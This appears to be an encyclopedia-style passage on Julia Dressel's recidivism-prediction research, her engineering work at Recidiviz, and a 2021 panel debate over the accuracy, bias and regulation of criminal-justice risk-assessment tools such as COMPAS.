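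Dressel made her strongest statement in the press release. Its headline was cautious, describing court software that "may be" no more accurate than people taking a web survey. But Dressel said the "entire use of recidivism prediction instruments in courtrooms should be called into question". She added that, together with earlier work on fairness, the results cast significant doubt on "the entire effort of predicting recidivism". The paper had cast doubt on *algorithmic* prediction. The release's wording is broader but in one way fairer, because the people had done no better than the algorithm.

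The data don't support either version as a conclusion about every tool, because Dressel and Farid tested one program on defendants from one county. For evidence about other programs, the Dartmouth College release cited a separate review in which eight of nine failed to make accurate predictions. Even if that review is right, it doesn't show that judges would do better without the programs.

But neither Dressel nor Farid called for abolishing the tools at the time. "We're not saying you shouldn't use them," Farid told Yong, adding that courts should understand the tools and that someone should have to prove they work first. Pacific Standard also reported that neither wanted courts to abandon them. Dressel's statement is justified if read as a demand for proof, but many readers of the release must have taken it as something stronger, a reading its wording encouraged.

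The data best support what she said at Harvard, at least for people and software predicting from a few facts about defendants in Broward County. Her claim also holds up fairly well against the 2020 re-test, in which algorithms beat people under several new conditions. Dressel replied in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that COMPAS was still only about 65 percent accurate and the LSI-R about 70 percent, and that courts should hold the tools to a higher standard. But accuracy alone is a poor standard, because COMPAS was far more than 70 percent accurate on violent crime and still did no better than always predicting that a defendant would not commit one.

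A harder objection to "neither predicts well" is that judges have to decide anyway. Lin told Yale Scientific that people are biased and inconsistent too, so even an imperfect tool could make their decisions more objective. In the same article, Dressel argued for relying less on the tools instead of trying to build better ones. She praised New York's 2020 bail reform, which let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without bail, whatever their predicted risk. "We shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial," she said. This position goes well beyond what she and Farid had asked for in 2018, and it doesn't depend on their experiment, since it would apply just as much to a tool that was right 95 percent of the time.

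## Software engineering at Apple and Recidiviz

Dressel went to work at Apple after graduating, and Pacific Standard described her as a software engineer there in its coverage of the study. She said in 2018 she was interested in criminal justice reform, and she later found a job that combined that interest with programming.

Dressel worked as a software engineer at Recidiviz, a nonprofit. In April 2021 she told TEN7 that she had come across it "pretty randomly" a couple of years earlier, and was excited to find an organisation that worked on mass incarceration and could use a software engineer. She did not say when she started, but she was probably one of its earlier employees, because she recalled that when Recidiviz was new, "we" used to say that getting one person out of prison would be a success.

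Recidiviz collects data from states as it comes in and shows officials how many people are in their corrections systems, where racial disparities exist, and what effect recent changes have had. Dressel said officials had previously found it hard to learn what was happening in a given month or how a trend had changed over time. She worked with several teams, but mainly on the data infrastructure behind these analyses.

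The organisation also makes tools for parole and probation officers. Serena Chang, a product manager there, said one person on supervision mostly wanted their officer to acknowledge they were human, "not just a number and a crime". Chang concluded that the tools should probably display people's names instead of their corrections ID numbers.

Dressel also returned to the subject of her thesis in early 2021, when she and Farid published "The Dangers of Risk Prediction in the Criminal Justice System", a case study meant mainly for undergraduate teaching. According to Park (2021), in *Fostering ethical thinking in computing*, MIT commissioned it as one of four for the first issue of a series on the ethics of computing. The editors collected four to six reviews of each case, half from computing and data science and half from the humanities, arts and social sciences. Farid, who admitted to being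 "a bit jaded" about academic reviewing, said the reviews had made the case study much stronger. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC)* (2026) still lists it among its teaching materials, with keywords including algorithmic bias, fairness and transparency.

Dressel gave the fullest account of her views as an engineer in two long discussions from April 2021. One is the podcast, a friendly interview in a series that TEN7 made with Recidiviz. The other is the UVA Law panel on risk assessment tools in sentencing, where federal judge Jed Rakoff asked the questions and some of the other speakers challenged her.

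### How old records shape new predictions

Dressel's argument starts with racial disparities in incarceration. She told both audiences that a Black adult in the United States is almost six times as likely as a white adult to be incarcerated, and a Hispanic adult around three times as likely as a non-Hispanic white adult. Black and Hispanic people make up about 29 percent of the population but 57 percent of prisoners, so as a group they are more than three times as likely as everyone else to be in prison.

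Developers must train models that predict recidivism on past cases, using records of whom the police arrested and the courts imprisoned. The models use the facts that best predict a return to the system, such as past convictions, age and employment. Dressel argued that these facts also reflect how the country has criminalised poverty, mental illness and people of colour. The models therefore give high scores to people who resemble those the system has repeatedly imprisoned. If courts then treat these people more harshly, the next records will show the same pattern. She added that a secret formula makes this worse, because officials start to treat its categories as objective truth.

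On the podcast she explained this with an analogy. Suppose someone trains a program to recognise apples on thousands of labelled pictures, but many of the pictures labelled "apple" show tomatoes. The program will identify a new picture of a tomato as an apple. In the same way, she said, a program trained on criminal justice records will predict that people will return to prison if they resemble those who have kept returning.

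The analogy covers only part of the problem. A tomato labelled as an apple is a mistake that someone could correct. Some criminal records mislead in this way, because arrests depend partly on where the police look. But Dressel also said that the records can accurately show what the *system* has done, and correcting labels doesn't help in that case.

Hellman made a similar distinction on the panel. Biased policing makes predictions less accurate. Other injustices have left members of minority groups poorer, and poverty often goes with higher crime rates, so a prediction that draws on poverty may well be accurate and still perpetuate the injustice. Better data would help with the first problem but not the second.

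When the podcast's host asked whether clean data would ever be possible, Dressel replied that the question was really how to get a criminal justice system without drastic racial bias. That is a good answer, but courts have to make decisions in the meantime, and judges without software also rely on the past. Hellman argued that a judge's own thinking is likely to carry old injustices too, so people should ask whether a tool makes decisions better or worse than they would be without it.

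### The case for using the tools

Hellman said she had a more mixed view of the tools than some of the other panelists. She didn't know how much weight she gave to different factors in her own decisions and doubted that judges knew either, whereas an algorithm can at least make the weights explicit.

She also questioned the usual assumption that a tool must not use race. She argued that including race might make a tool more accurate and fairer. For example, if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, an earlier arrest is weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one, and a tool that ignores race can't adjust for this. She also argued that the law is less clearly against using race than most developers think.

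Chohlas-Wood, who had argued that the tools could make judges more consistent, also saw openness as an advantage. When a court publishes its formula, defendants can see exactly how it measures risk and can contest it. He agreed that a secret formula loses this advantage. He said nobody would let a private company decide who got vaccinated first by a method the public couldn't inspect.

Eaglin thought publication was far from enough. She wanted to know why developers had chosen their data. She said they often count low-level arrests, because those records are easy to get, but leave out white-collar crime. A defendant could read the whole formula and still not learn why it counts some kinds of offence as signs of danger and ignores others.

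Chohlas-Wood also gave two examples that count against part of Dressel's argument. Dressel had told TEN7 that bias is "built in" when a tool harms one group more than others however people use it. In one example, judges ignore a very biased algorithm, so it changes nothing. In the other, they use a perfectly fair algorithm only when they want to jail Black defendants. So "built in" describes a tool's scores better than its effects, which depend on how judges use the scores. Chohlas-Wood said there had been too little research on how judges do this.

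### What "accurate" means for a probability

Rakoff asked Dressel about studies that found the tools wrong 25 to 30 percent of the time. She replied that COMPAS was even less accurate, at around 65 percent, and that a mistake could be disastrous for someone awaiting trial or a sentence.

Hellman questioned what "accurate" meant here. A forecast of a 75 percent chance of rain may be right even if the day stays dry. Likewise, if a tool gives someone a 70 percent chance of reoffending, nothing that person does can prove the figure right or wrong. Researchers can only check it across many people. The figure is accurate if 70 out of every 100 people with that score reoffend.

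Rakoff didn't see the practical difference, since the tool would still be wrong about the other 30. A court that locks up all 100 will indeed lock up 30 people who would not have reoffended, but Hellman was right about the measurement. Suppose a tool gives every defendant either a 35 or a 65 percent chance of reoffending, and both figures are exactly right. If a researcher turns them into yes-or-no predictions, only 65 percent of those will come true. The accuracy is low because the outcomes are uncertain, even though the probabilities are correct.

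Dressel accepted the point and said the studies she had in mind used "very, very binary classification", which counted each score as either right or wrong, as her own experiment had.

She then raised another difficulty, that using a score can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants high risk, and 60 of them would be arrested again if released. If the court detains 50 of them at random, police will rearrest only about 30 before trial. A researcher who counted the detained people as not rearrested would conclude that the tool had been wrong about 70 of the 100, when it was wrong about 40. Leaving the detained people out would solve the problem in this example, but judges don't detain people at random. As Hellman noted, nobody has data on what the detained people would have done.

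A high score can also help cause the outcome it predicts, because an officer who supervises someone more closely as a result has more chances to catch them breaking a rule. These effects skew accuracy figures in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell whether a published figure is too high or too low.

### Tools bought without performance rules

Dressel thought the tools' exact accuracy mattered less than the fact that few places required them to meet any standard. At the Berkman Klein Center in 2018, she had asked who was responsible for regulating them. In 2021 her answer was, in effect, hardly anyone. She said agencies had acquired the tools the way a court district acquires Microsoft Office, with many promises that they would help judges and parole boards. Until recently, few people had known that courts used the tools, and there had been little demand for proof that they worked.

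Rakoff pointed out a gap in the law that makes this easier. If a prosecutor introduced a score as evidence, the defence could challenge it under the Daubert standard, which many courts use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. The court would then have to look at the error rate. The defence cannot bring this challenge when judges consult the scores themselves at sentencing.

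Dressel's main example of weak legislation was California's Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* describes the bill as requiring the purchase and use of such tools for decisions about pretrial detention. Dressel called the bill a poor attempt to regulate the tools. She particularly criticized how it handled checking that they kept working, but she did not go through its provisions.

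The bill still illustrates her worry well. Ending cash bail would free some of the people who are in jail because they can't pay, but under SB 10 a high risk score could have kept them there anyway. New York's bail reform, which she had praised, avoided this for many people.

Hellman saw no reason state legislatures couldn't require developers to validate their tools and keep them up to date. Eaglin agreed that they could, but said they lacked the will, partly because the tools seem objective. She said legislatures weren't even asking whether a tool's data came from the state that would use it. In Wisconsin, she said, the Department of Corrections had adopted one tool and the Judicial Council had proposed another, and nobody really knew who had chosen which tool or why.

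Rules like these would address Dressel's complaint about unproven software but not her argument about history, because a tool could pass an accuracy test by learning the patterns she objected to.

### Needs instead of risk

To address that problem, Dressel thought courts should use information about a defendant's housing, work and health to find out what the person needs. Courts often use it instead to estimate the risk that the person poses. A lack of housing, for example, counts as a risk factor, so a homeless defendant may have to wait for trial in jail. Dressel would have the court help the person find somewhere to live, and would have someone with a mental illness get treatment instead of prison.

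The makers of the tools might say they already do this. Equivant had said that most of COMPAS's questions assess needs. The disagreement is about what an unmet need should lead to, and Dressel did not want it to become a reason for locking someone up. Chohlas-Wood's view was partly compatible with hers. He thought risk assessments were good at helping courts prevent reoffending and poor at supporting rehabilitation, so courts should decide which goal they want to pursue before choosing a tool.

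Eaglin supported Dressel's general point but saw a danger in acting on it through the courts. Developers had already begun to offer "risk and needs" assessments. She said that people who get help this way do so under threat of punishment and may have to pay for it, while services outside the criminal justice system remain scarce. Dressel's proposal therefore works best if people can get housing and treatment without being arrested.

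Dressel told TEN7 that courts shouldn't base decisions on what they think someone might do. But when a judge has to decide whether to release a person charged with a serious assault, knowing that the person needs treatment doesn't settle whether they are an immediate danger to someone else.

### Predicting what a policy will do

Dressel did not reject prediction altogether. When an audience member at the panel asked whether algorithms could help reduce incarceration without the usual pitfalls, Chohlas-Wood described texting people personalised reminders of their court dates, so that they don't miss one and face arrest. Dressel described Recidiviz's work on proposed laws, in which staff used records of how people had moved through a state's system to project how a new policy would change the whole system, including its racial disparities. She called this "pretty different" from making a prediction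 about an individual.

A made-up example shows how such a projection can work. A state has 10,000 prisoners, 4,500 of them Black and 5,500 white. Each year its courts send 400 people to prison for a certain offence, for two years each, so about 800 of the prisoners are there for that offence at any time. If the legislature cuts the sentence to 18 months, that number will eventually fall to 600. If 60 percent of the people imprisoned for the offence are Black, the prisons will hold 120 fewer Black people and 80 fewer white people, and the Black share of all prisoners will fall from 45 to about 44.7 percent. If only 20 percent are Black, the share will rise to about 45.5 percent.

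Dressel said that Recidiviz could warn a state when a change was "dangerous" because it would deepen racial disparities. The second version of the example would deepen them, but it would also mean 40 fewer Black prisoners. She wanted the system to be both smaller and fairer, but legislators may sometimes have to choose between the two. They can use projections to see what each option would do.

Her distinction between the two kinds of prediction is sound, even though both rely on the same unjust history. A risk score uses arrests as a stand-in for crime, so biased policing distorts it. A projection of the prison population is about what the system itself does, which prison records measure fairly directly. Nobody loses their freedom under a projection because they resemble other people in the data. But a bad projection could help pass a bad law, which would affect far more people than one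 wrong score. Projections can also fail because people respond to new laws. If a sentence becomes shorter, for instance, prosecutors may charge a more serious offence.

Dressel told TEN7 that Recidiviz introduced its tools slowly, in one case district by district, and checked their effects, sometimes after a couple of months, before going further. It also tracked what she called "backstop metrics" for signs of harm. If one moved towards a "danger zone", the staff would pause, find out why and, if necessary, withdraw the tool and rethink it. She contrasted this approach with Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things".

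These precautions are sensible, and they partly provide the proof that she had demanded from the makers of COMPAS. But she didn't say which measures Recidiviz used or how bad they had to get before it withdrew a tool, and she gave no example of a tool it had withdrawn. A couple of months is long enough to notice a sudden rise in returns to prison, but too short to learn how many people reoffend within two years, the period used in her study.

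Recidiviz still builds data tools for state corrections agencies. Its team lists from April 2025 and August 2026 do not include Dressel.
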